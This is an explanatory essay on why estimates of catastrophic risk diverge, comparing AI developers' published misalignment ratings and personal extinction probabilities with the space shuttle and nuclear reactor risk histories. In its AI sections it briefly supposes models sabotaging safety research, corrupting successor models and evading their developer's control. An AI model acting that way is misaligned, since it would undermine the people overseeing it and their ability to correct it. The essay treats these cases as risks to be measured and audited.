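# Why AI developers' estimates of catastrophic risk diverge, and how to audit them

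## What a catastrophic risk estimate says

A catastrophic risk estimate is a statement, in numbers or words, of how likely a very severe harm is over a given period or number of uses. Engineers make such estimates for rockets and nuclear reactors. Companies that build advanced AI now publish them too, often as a one-word rating. Some of their researchers and executives also give personal probabilities in interviews and on social media, and these can appear very different from the companies' published estimates.

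In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Misalignment means, roughly, that an AI system acts in ways its developer would reject. On September 8 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment, wrote that AI could kill all humans and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios quoted the post in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

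Anthropic comes up often in this subject because it publishes long Risk Reports on its models, including a 186-page report in August. The length of these reports is not evidence that its models are more dangerous than those of a company that publishes less.

### The parts of an estimate

To compare two estimates, a reader needs to know which harm each one concerns, which systems it covers, what period or number of uses it applies to, what safeguards are in place, and what condition, if any, it depends on.

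Published estimates of AI risk differ in which harm they cover. A person's p(doom) is their own probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects several of these estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Extinction is only one way for things to go really badly, so a person could consistently give 25% for Amodei's event and 3% for Hinton's. We therefore can't tell from these figures which of the two men is more worried.

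The systems an estimate covers matter as much. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, each Risk Report has a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The report covers every model the company has released by that date, plus any internal model the company judges significantly riskier, in certain respects, than those in an earlier report. The coverage date for the August report was July 15. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the August report's misalignment rating applies only to present models, though it takes into account the ways they might corrupt their successors. An estimate for "AI" with no further detail could cover every developer's systems, including ones not yet built.

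Exposure is the part of an estimate most easily lost in retelling. If the yearly chance of a disaster is a steady $p$, the chance of at least one in $n$ years is $1-(1-p)^n$, so 10% over a decade is about 1.05% a year. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-10 chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. If that means one flight in ten will crash, few people would board. If it means a one-in-10 chance of at least one crash over, say, 10 million flights, the risk per flight is about 1 in 95 million, and most people would board. Extinction is closer to the first reading because it would kill everyone, so anyone who believes in a 10% chance that AI kills all humans must also believe they have at least a 10% chance of being killed by AI.

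Some estimates don't specify the number of years or uses over which the harm is counted. Anthropic's policy lists what a Risk Report must contain, including threat models (the routes by which a model could cause harm), evidence about capabilities and an overall risk assessment, but the list includes neither a period nor a number of uses. Individuals can be even vaguer. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, who sees a "meaningful risk" that people will disastrously and permanently lose control of AI "in the very near term". That could mean 2% within three years or 30% by next summer.

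A risk estimate also depends on which safeguards it assumes. Anthropic monitors what its models do and screens requests with classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous content. Its risk ratings account for these safeguards, so they hold only while the safeguards stay in place. The company therefore commits in its policy to maintain the practices it has described or report any changes. Someone who assumes that thieves will copy a model and run it without filters is estimating a different risk.

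Conditions are easy to miss because they sit in an "if". Christiano also wrote, in a statement that Axios quotes, that "If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", people will, he expects, permanently lose control of it, and that most people could then die. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human.) An overall probability of disaster by this route needs three factors:

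$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{built that way}) \times P(\text{control lost} \mid \text{built}) \times P(\text{mass death} \mid \text{control lost})$$

If the three factors are 30%, 80% and 50%, their product is 12%. If only the first changes, to 5%, the product drops to 2%. These numbers are made up, but two people could agree with everything Christiano wrote and still give estimates that differ by a factor of six. Anthropic also makes its claim conditional. In a passage on automated research that Mowshowitz quotes, the company calls very large impacts "at least plausible" if AI becomes able to do nearly everything humans do to advance research in key fields, and it reports no consensus on a specific likelihood.

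### Probability and expected harm

In everyday speech, "risk" can mean either the chance that something happens or its expected harm, which is the probability of each possible outcome times the size of its harm, added up over all outcomes. A 1 in 100 chance of an accident that kills 100 people has an expected harm of one death. So does a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident that kills 10 million people, although that accident is 100,000 times less likely.

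For misalignment, Anthropic chose expected harm in its August report. It defined the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that its safeguards fail to prevent, and it split each part of that risk into three factors:

$$\text{risk} = p \times H \times u$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the misalignment occurs, $H$ is the expected harm if it does, and $u$ is the fraction of that harm that gets past the safeguards. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity. It is true by definition, and its usefulness depends on whether anyone can measure the terms.

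For the largest harms, even a very low probability can mean high expected harm. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all of them, which many would call "very low", amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. A company that rates expected harm as "low" therefore either has a minute probability in mind or means low for a catastrophe. Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", so either reading is possible. When Anthropic repeated the new rating in a later system card, the document it publishes alongside a model, it put the risk at "low rather than very low", which shows that the estimate rose but not by how much.

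An April 2026 risk update for the model Claude Mythos Preview is easier to read in this respect, because Anthropic put the potential magnitude of the harm and its likelihood under separate headings. The magnitude is still complicated to interpret, because the company was giving priority to cases in which a model greatly increases the likelihood of major harms that later, more powerful systems would start. The harm in these cases is itself a change in probability. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sabotaging safety research in a way that kills nobody at the time and may go unnoticed, but raises the probability of a later disaster from 5% to 15%. The model's expected contribution to the probability of that disaster is 1 in 10,000.

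### Absolute, marginal and residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. Absolute risk is all the risk a system poses, and marginal risk is what it adds to the risk that other systems already pose. One figure can be both residual and absolute. Anthropic combines the two in its policy, where it promises to analyse the "remaining absolute risk" for each threat, meaning the risk left after mitigations.

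A spokesperson could truthfully quote any of three risk figures for the same model. Suppose that, without safeguards, a model would have a 1 in 100 chance per year of helping someone carry out a deadly biological attack. If filters stop nine in ten of these attacks, the residual risk is 1 in 1,000. If nine in ten of the attackers who get past the filters would have managed equally well with a competitor's model, the marginal risk is 1 in 10,000.

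The argument for marginal risk is that it measures how much a company's own decision changes the risk. Anthropic's previous policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the February 2026 version, reasoning that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

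Marginal risk estimates become misleading when every company relies on them. Suppose ten companies offer equally dangerous models, and the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 as long as at least one of the models is available. Withdrawing any single model wouldn't change that chance, so each company can correctly report a marginal risk of zero even though the total risk is still 1 in 1,000. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. The company commits to acknowledging significant absolute risk even where its marginal contribution is small. If marginal analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report.

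### What counts as a catastrophe

Anthropic deliberately defines "catastrophic risk" loosely. A footnote to the policy uses the term in its plain sense, the risk of the gravest harms that advanced AI might cause, and gives two examples: threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Separate compliance documents cover legal thresholds. The policy is more specific in some places. For novel biological weapons, the standard is an event with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

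California's legislature drew its line in numbers. Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, concerns "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. As the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has it, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model, or the model's use, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

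- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature excluded lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also excluded information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models. This last exclusion is a sort of marginal test, but its baseline is a world without foundation models. A developer therefore cannot use it on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, whereas Anthropic's marginal analysis does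 compare its models with those of rivals.

Each definition covers cases that the other excludes. An AI agent that steals $1.2 billion on its own initiative meets California's threshold but would hardly destabilise global systems. A long run of smaller incidents that together wreck a country's institutions could be catastrophic under Anthropic's definition even if no single incident meets California's threshold. A $2 billion cyberattack in which a hacker closely directs a model also seems to fall outside the California statute, because a human was overseeing the model's conduct.

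The threshold of 50 was a choice: it was more than 100 people in an earlier version of the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis, and had dropped to 50 by a later one. With the same models and safeguards, halving the threshold can only raise the probability of crossing it or leave it unchanged. The death of everyone would be about 160 million times as many deaths as 50, and people call both "catastrophic".

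A numerical threshold at least gives different companies the same question to answer. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Even a precise definition can lose detail in summary, though. Brookings gives the threshold for human harm as more than 50 deaths, but under the statute an incident that seriously injures 60 people and kills none would also count.

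### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. If it rains on about 30% of the days on which a weather forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If it rains on 60% of them, the forecasts were too low. A single day can't show whether the forecaster is calibrated, because a 30% forecast allows for both rain and sunshine. A forecaster can also be calibrated without knowing which days are more likely to be wet. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

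A forecast of a rare event that can happen only once can be checked against only one outcome. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance over the coming decade, another gives it 1%, and the disaster doesn't happen. The first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the evidence favours the second by only 1.1 to 1. Someone who trusted them equally at the start should now favour the second by 52 to 48. If the disaster does happen, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 10 to 1. That is much stronger, but it still doesn't show that either forecaster is calibrated, since events with a 1% chance do sometimes happen. If the disaster is extinction, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

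Ratings in words are even harder to check. Nobody can compare a "low" rating with how often "low" risks came true until someone states what frequency "low" stands for. Rocket failure rates are easier to check because every launch is a trial. A few dozen launches can fairly test a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10. One or two early failures would discredit a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000, but no rocket flies often enough to confirm it.

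## The space shuttle: 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100

NASA flew the space shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and on two of those flights the whole crew died. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into the 25th flight, in 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in 2003. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely they were to lose a shuttle. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Appendix F of the commission's report, gives a range from about 1 in 100 per flight to 1 in 100,000, with the higher probabilities coming from working engineers and the lower from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

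Some of the shuttle risk estimates were for the boosters, some for the main engines and some for the whole vehicle, and the engineers disagreed a good deal among themselves. People usually retell the story as two groups giving two answers to one question.

### Where the figures came from

The low figure is best documented for the solid rocket boosters, the two large rockets that lift the shuttle for its first two minutes. NASA needed their failure probability because it planned to launch spacecraft carrying plutonium, and the White House wanted the odds of a nuclear accident before it approved such a mission. According to Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the first study put the boosters' launch failure rate at about 1 in 40. NASA replaced that figure, based on engineering judgment, with 1 in 1,000 or as little as 1 in 10,000. The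 Air Force objected that the analysts had gathered failure data and then disregarded it, apparently because their sponsor told them to. NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

A few weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, explained the 1 in 100,000 figure to two House subcommittees. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, he called it a "design objective" that NASA had reached by engineering judgment, not calculation, and added that NASA had built the boosters to that level. Giving designers a target is reasonable, but his explanation included no measurement of whether they met it. Feynman found the same confusion between target and finding in a 1985 NASA document's statement that, for a crewed vehicle, "the probability of mission success is necessarily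 very close to 1.0". He couldn't tell whether this meant that the probability is close to 1 or that it ought to be.

*Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) recounts that NASA required its early risk analysts to use the opinions of its own experts as data. The experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 without any formal analysis. Largely because of that figure, the studies gave a loss rate for the whole shuttle of one in several thousand flights.

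NASA management also gave Feynman a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 for the main engines, and senior officials had used the same figure for the whole shuttle. These estimates can't all be right. If the boosters and the engines each destroy one flight in 100,000, together they destroy about one in 50,000, without counting the heat shield. Since the figure was the same for the parts and the whole, it probably didn't come from an analysis of either.

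NASA had a reason to distrust calculated risk estimates. During the Apollo programme, its analysts had put the chance of a successful moon mission below 5%, and Silveira told Congress that the results were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study". Paté-Cornell and Dillon partly side with NASA, because the Apollo analysts had entered a cautiously high failure rate for each subsystem instead of an average one, and the effect compounds across subsystems. If a mission needs 100 parts to work and each really fails 1 time in 1,000, the mission succeeds 90% of the time. An analyst who cautiously enters 3 in 100 for every part gets a success rate of 5%. Better inputs would have fixed this, but NASA managers gave up the method. A few years later, according to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, people at NASA were casually quoting failure probabilities of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million.

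Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges so that ground control could destroy it if it was falling towards a city. Senior NASA officials told him that the shuttle was too safe to need them. Ullian looked at earlier solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. That count includes the first few flights of each new rocket, when designers are still finding their mistakes, so Appendix F suggests a failure rate of 1 in 50 for mature rockets, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care in choosing and inspecting parts. It says that 1 in 1,000 was not achievable with the technology of the day. Since each shuttle had two boosters, a failure rate of 1 in 100 per booster meant about 1 in 50 per flight.

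This argument depends on whether the older rockets' failure rates apply to the shuttle's boosters. Silveira argued that they didn't, because the historical rates ignored advances in design and the extra margins built into crewed vehicles. His objection has some merit. A federal panel on nuclear launches, working from 1,903 earlier solid-rocket launches, put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, much lower than Ullian's figure. But its members told Congress that they couldn't "stretch the historical data" to 1 in 100,000. Better design would have had to cut the failure rate for mature rockets by a factor of 2,000 to reach that figure.

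The working engineers Feynman questioned were mostly talking about the main engines. These had run for about 250,000 seconds in tests and flights and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. Feynman guessed that at least one more surprise would turn up in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that is one surprise in 500 engine-missions. The shuttle has three engines, but it can abort with two, and some failures would affect only one engine. He therefore put the risk from unknown engine faults at no less than 1 in 500 per flight, to which the risk from known but unsolved faults had to be added.

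Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the engines, put the total at 1 in 300. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, gave 1 in 10,000. The estimates therefore don't split cleanly between engineers and managers, because Rocketdyne's was closer to management's figure, a factor of 10 away, than to the Marshall engineers', a factor of 33 away.

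The best-known evidence is a poll that Feynman took at Marshall. In a lecture, Feynman (1987) recalled asking to meet a few engineers without managers, but managers were there anyway. He asked them to write down the probability that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail. Three engineers wrote about 1 in 200. A manager, Mr. Lovingood, wrote "Cannot quantify" and described how NASA determines reliability. Feynman told him he had weaseled and pressed him for a number. Lovingood put the chance of success at 100 percent, then added "minus epsilon", meaning minus a very small quantity. Asked how small, he said 1 in 100,000.

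Feynman had everyone write down an answer before hearing the others, as people who run structured polls also do. Otherwise the evidence is thin, because it covers four people, Feynman recounted it later from memory as a funny story, and the engineers' estimate of 1 in 200 doesn't quite match the 1 in 300 in Appendix F.

Lovingood may not have believed his number, either. He had first declined to give one, and 1 in 100,000 may only have been the figure he knew a NASA manager was supposed to give.

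Feynman concluded that the chance of failure was "of the order of a percent", and added that it was difficult to be more accurate. A 1 in 100 chance of failure for each of the two boosters, plus 1 in 200 for the engines, adds up to about 2.5%, which is of the same order.

### How the standards loosened

Rubber O-rings about a quarter-inch thick sealed the joints between the booster's sections. Morton Thiokol, the contractor, had expected ignition pressure to squeeze each joint shut, but it bowed the booster's wall outward and opened the joint slightly. The rubber then had to spring back within a fraction of a second to keep the seal. On several flights, hot gas eroded the rings or blew past them. NASA reviewed the damage and kept approving launches, partly because the earlier flights had returned safely.

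Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first pull of the trigger is little comfort for the next. The comparison slightly overstates the point, because a safe flight is some evidence of safety. But a flight that returns with a scorched seal is different evidence from one that returns with a clean seal, and NASA counted both as successes. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later analysis by Kaplan showing that the near misses before Challenger could already have pointed to a much higher failure probability.

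The reviewers also claimed that the O-rings had "a safety factor of three". On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius, and in an experiment, a ring failed only when it was cut a full radius deep. In engineering, a bridge has a safety factor of three if it can carry three times its expected load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor. The O-rings were not designed to erode, so by the same reasoning they had no safety factor either.

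A mathematical model supported the claim, but NASA's analysts had fitted its curve to data on a similar material, and some of the data points were twice or half what the curve predicted, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been unusual. The model also did not account for temperature. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, and Challenger launched at 29°F, when the rubber was much stiffer.

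NASA loosened its standard for certifying engine parts. It began with a rule like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified a part for a given time only if two samples ran for twice that time without failing. Turbine blades in the fuel pump tended to crack, and the earliest known cracks appeared after 1,375 seconds, adjusted to full power. The original rule would have allowed about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375.

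NASA defended the 1,375-second figure by pointing to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack. Half of 3,800 is 1,900, so 1,375 looked cautious. But two other turbines that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The first crack may also have formed before 1,375 seconds, since the previous inspection had been at 1,100 and later tests produced cracks at 1,150. Finally, although the FAA counts a crack as a failure, NASA began counting only blades that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that this might be safe in practice, because three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades and none had broken, but he objected that nobody knew whether cracks always grew that slowly.

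The shuttle's flight software was the exception, and Feynman saw no gradual lowering of standards there. One group wrote it and a separate group tested it as a suspicious customer would. Any error the testers found counted as serious, even though it had harmed nobody, and the programmers traced its origin. Some managers, however, had recently suggested cutting the tests because they were expensive and seldom found anything. The software came from the same agency, with the same budget worries and launch schedule, so those pressures can't by themselves explain what happened with the boosters.

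### What the flight record could show

Before Challenger, NASA had 24 safe flights. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of such a run was

$$0.99^{24} \approx 0.79$$

and if the risk was 1 in 100,000 it was 0.9998. The safe flights therefore favoured management's figure, but only by a factor of about 1.3. Someone who began with even odds between the two should have moved to 56% for management. Even a perfect record over all 135 flights would have favoured 1 in 100,000 by less than 4 to 1, and it would take about 230 safe flights in a row to reach 10 to 1.

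A single loss is far more informative than a safe flight. Twenty-four safe flights followed by a loss are about 790 times as probable if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 as they are if it is 1 in 100,000. This holds even on the most charitable reading, that management's figure covered only the boosters, because a booster failed.

For the programme as a whole, with two losses in 135 flights, the comparison is

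$$\frac{0.01^2 \times 0.99^{133}}{0.00001^2 \times 0.99999^{133}} \approx 260{,}000$$

The chance of exactly two losses is 24% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, but less than one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000, as management estimated. Someone who had started out 1,000 to 1 in favour of management's estimate should therefore have ended up about 260 to 1 against it.

This doesn't show that 1 in 100 was correct. The observed rate is 1 in 67.5, and the flight record is only about 1.15 times as likely at that rate as at 1 in 100. The calculation also assumes that the risk stayed constant over 30 years, which it didn't.

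### How the official number moved

NASA could have had a better estimate before the accident. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) lists successive estimates of the risk of losing the crew. In 1982 a consultancy, J. H. Wiggins Co., used engineering judgment to estimate the risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later R. K. Weatherwax, of the firm SERA, took a similar approach with more failure data and got about 1 in 35.

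After Challenger, NASA gradually adopted probabilistic risk assessment. In this method, analysts list the chains of events that could destroy the vehicle, estimate the probability of each step, multiply the probabilities along each chain and combine the results. The later estimates were as follows.

| When | Chance of losing a shuttle, per flight | Scope or method |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgment |
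| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | More use of failure data |
| Before the Galileo launch | 1 in 78 (median) | Ascent only |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | Ascent, entry and landing; some systems |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Like 1995, without integrating the elements |
| 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full assessment, after Columbia |

Paté-Cornell and Dillon give a range of 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 for the 1995 estimate and note that the analysts left out some components and some external causes. The estimated risk fell in 1998 and rose again after the Columbia accident. A NASA spokesman told The New York Times (2005) that it had risen "because we have a better understanding" of the shuttle. By then NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or about 1 in 57.

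An assessment of this kind can only add up the chains of events that somebody has thought of and taken seriously. In the early 1990s, analysts attributed about 10% of the shuttle's total risk to the heat-shield tiles on its underside, partly because insulation might break off the external fuel tank and hit them. In 2001, Paté-Cornell and Dillon pointed out that different NASA centers managed the tank and the tiles. Two years later, a piece of the tank's foam insulation punctured a different part of the heat shield, the front edge of Columbia's wing, and hot gas got in on re-entry.

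In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's final risk model and 30 years of flight experience to estimate the shuttle's risk at each stage of the program. The estimate for the first flight was 1 in 12. An earlier version, in a Florida Today report quoted by Westgard (2011) in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, up to and including Challenger. Hamlin found that the risk hardly improved over those 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it later fell in steps, mostly after accidents, to almost a tenth of its starting level. The estimated risk also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a federal directive, and more debris struck the orbiter.

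If these figures are right, the engineers who said 1 in 100 underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten. One reason may be that Appendix F lowered the failure rate to reflect mature rockets, and the shuttle wasn't mature. Benjamin and colleagues found that, across 19 launch systems, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% over the long run.

The retrospective figures have a weakness too, because analysts built the model knowing how both shuttles had been lost. The flight record through the loss of Challenger fits 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 about equally well. At the Florida Today odds, 24 safe flights in a row had only a 7% chance, against 79% at 1 in 100, but a loss on the 25th was ten times as likely, so the two effects nearly cancel.

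Benjamin and colleagues also estimate that a detailed assessment done just before Challenger, without hindsight, would have put the risk at about a fifth of its actual level. If the actual risk was 1 in 10, the analysts would have reported 1 in 50, which is far too low but still 2,000 times management's figure.

### Vaughan's objection

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes managers overriding engineers. It found that managers at NASA and Thiokol at first didn't see that the joint was faulty, left it unrepaired once they did, and came to accept the danger as part of flying. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers reversed the advice after Marshall officials challenged it. One of the managers, Mr. Lund, changed his mind after someone told him to take off his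 "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". The engineers went on objecting, but the commission found that the people who made the final decision didn't know that.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan started from a similar suspicion. According to Jones, she had a theory that competitive pressure drives organisations to break rules, and Challenger looked like a good example. Then she found that the apparent violations had followed the rules. For instance, the commission had taken a waiver to be a decision to ignore a launch constraint, but at NASA it was a formal decision made after a risk assessment. NASA had put the O-ring damage through its standard safety process and classed it as an "acceptable risk".

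Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Engineers and managers saw damage that the design didn't allow for, analysed it, flew again and came to regard it as normal. They then judged the next, slightly worse case against that new normal. In her words, "It was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster." She placed ultimate responsibility on the top administrators who had committed NASA to cheap and frequent flights, and she thought that blaming middle managers had drawn attention away from them.

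Much of the original story still holds, including the gap between the estimates of 1 in 200 and 1 in 100,000 and the argument on the night before the launch. But Vaughan undermines the idea that engineers had always judged the O-rings too dangerous to fly while managers knowingly gambled. An engineer can believe that the shuttle fails once in 100 flights and still approve the next one. If that estimate is right, the flight has a 99% chance of succeeding, so the approval will rarely look like a mistake.

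The loss of Columbia, 17 years after Challenger, is good evidence for Vaughan's view. Foam had struck the orbiter on earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept the strikes much as it had accepted O-ring erosion, despite a reorganisation meant to prevent this. The board that investigated the loss drew on her analysis and concluded that other managers in the same position would have acted the same way.

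Jones has two reservations. He says Vaughan doesn't mention that people can faithfully follow bad rules. NASA's launch process, for example, required quantitative data to cancel a flight, and engineers worried about unprecedented cold had little to offer. He also thinks culture matters less than design. The shuttle's crew sat beside the rockets with no means of escape, and better communication would not have changed that.

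Feynman's view was closer to Vaughan's than the usual retelling suggests. He suspected that NASA had exaggerated the shuttle's merits to win money from Congress, and that its leaders then preferred not to hear about the engineers' difficulties, but he admitted that many people had told him this theory was wrong. In Appendix F he left open the possibility that managers "sincerely believed" their figure. If they did, questioning them in 1985 about their honesty would have revealed no problem, but Ullian's count of 121 failed rockets would still have contradicted their figure.

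## Nuclear reactors and the Boeing 737 MAX

A formal analysis does not guarantee a reliable estimate of risk. NASA's managers had no such analysis behind their figure of 1 in 100,000 for the shuttle. In 1975 the US nuclear regulator published a far more careful calculation of reactor risk, but a little over three years later it declared the overall result unreliable. Boeing formally assessed the safety of the flight-control software on its 737 MAX, and that software then played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people. The nuclear analysts' clearest mistake was to be too sure of their answer. Boeing relied on an assumption about how quickly pilots react, despite having evidence against it.

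### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated American reactors until 1975, had tried to estimate their risk before. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covers these attempts. A 1957 study described the damage a major accident could do but had no method for calculating its probability. Some experts refused to give a number because they thought nobody could know it. In the mid-1960s a contractor produced estimates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The commission didn't believe the estimates and didn't publish the work.

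The next attempt was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. It took three years and involved 60 people, directed by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. Commercial reactors of the kind it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, so the team had no accidents to count. Instead, it had to calculate the probability of an accident from the failure rates of pumps, pipes and valves and the error rates of the people who ran them.

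The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backwards through everything that could cause it, joining the causes with "and" or "or".

Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if their power supply fails. If each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the power supply 1 time in 1,000, the fault tree gives a failure probability of about

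$$0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011$$

The event tree then multiplies this by the chance of a broken pipe, which gives roughly one meltdown in 900,000 years. These numbers are made up, but the real study used the same kind of arithmetic for thousands of accident paths.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors the country expected to have by about 1980. The team said its estimate could be off by a factor of five either way, so the yearly chance per reactor could be anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. It also found that most meltdowns would kill nobody in the short term, because the radioactivity would mostly stay inside the plant or in the ground.

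The executive summary compared these results with familiar dangers, saying that accidents at the 100 reactors were as likely as meteorites to kill a thousand people at once. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission had told Congress that the odds of a major accident were like those of drawing four of a kind at poker, twice. Poker odds can be calculated exactly, but the reactor figure depended on thousands of uncertain inputs. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history on the regulator's own blog, concedes that the summary presented the low probabilities with an assurance that "belied its underlying uncertainty".

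### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is right only if the two pumps fail independently. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that break because the same crew maintained both incorrectly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Even a small share of common-cause failures changes the result a great deal. If two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100 and do so independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables the other one too. These shared failures happen 1 time in 1,000, and the chance that both safeguards fail is

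$$0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.0011$$

That is about 11 times the first answer, even though each safeguard is as reliable as before. A third safeguard of the same kind hardly helps if the shared cause disables it too. All three would still fail together about 1 time in 1,000, compared with 1 time in a million if they were independent.

Common causes also remove warnings. If three safeguards failed independently, the first two would fail and the third would hold about 99 times for every time all three failed. Operators would have many chances to notice a problem. But a fire that destroys all three at once may be the first sign of trouble.

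In 1977, after complaints from Congress that the Reactor Safety Study had given a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC asked a group of seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) was especially scathing about one common-cause calculation for three neighbouring control rods, which operators insert to stop the chain reaction.

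A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, three given rods all fail 1 time in a trillion. If all three fail in 1% of the cases where one does, they all fail 1 time in a million. Rasmussen's team took 1 in a trillion as a lower bound and 1 in a million as an upper bound, multiplied them together and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. An ordinary average of the same bounds gives 1 in 2 million, a probability 500 times as high. Nobody had a good reason to prefer one kind of average, and the lower bound was absurd because it assumed that rods never fail from a common cause. The reviewers wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." They added that this calculation mattered no more to the study's overall conclusions than many others, and had drawn the most criticism because its mathematics was so clearly defined.

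In March 1975, seven months before the final Reactor Safety Study came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Builders had broken the rules on keeping the systems' cables apart. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all 11 relief valves, and their only source of extra water was a pump meant for another purpose. They got the valves working in time. Yet the study did not present fire as an important way for an accident to start.

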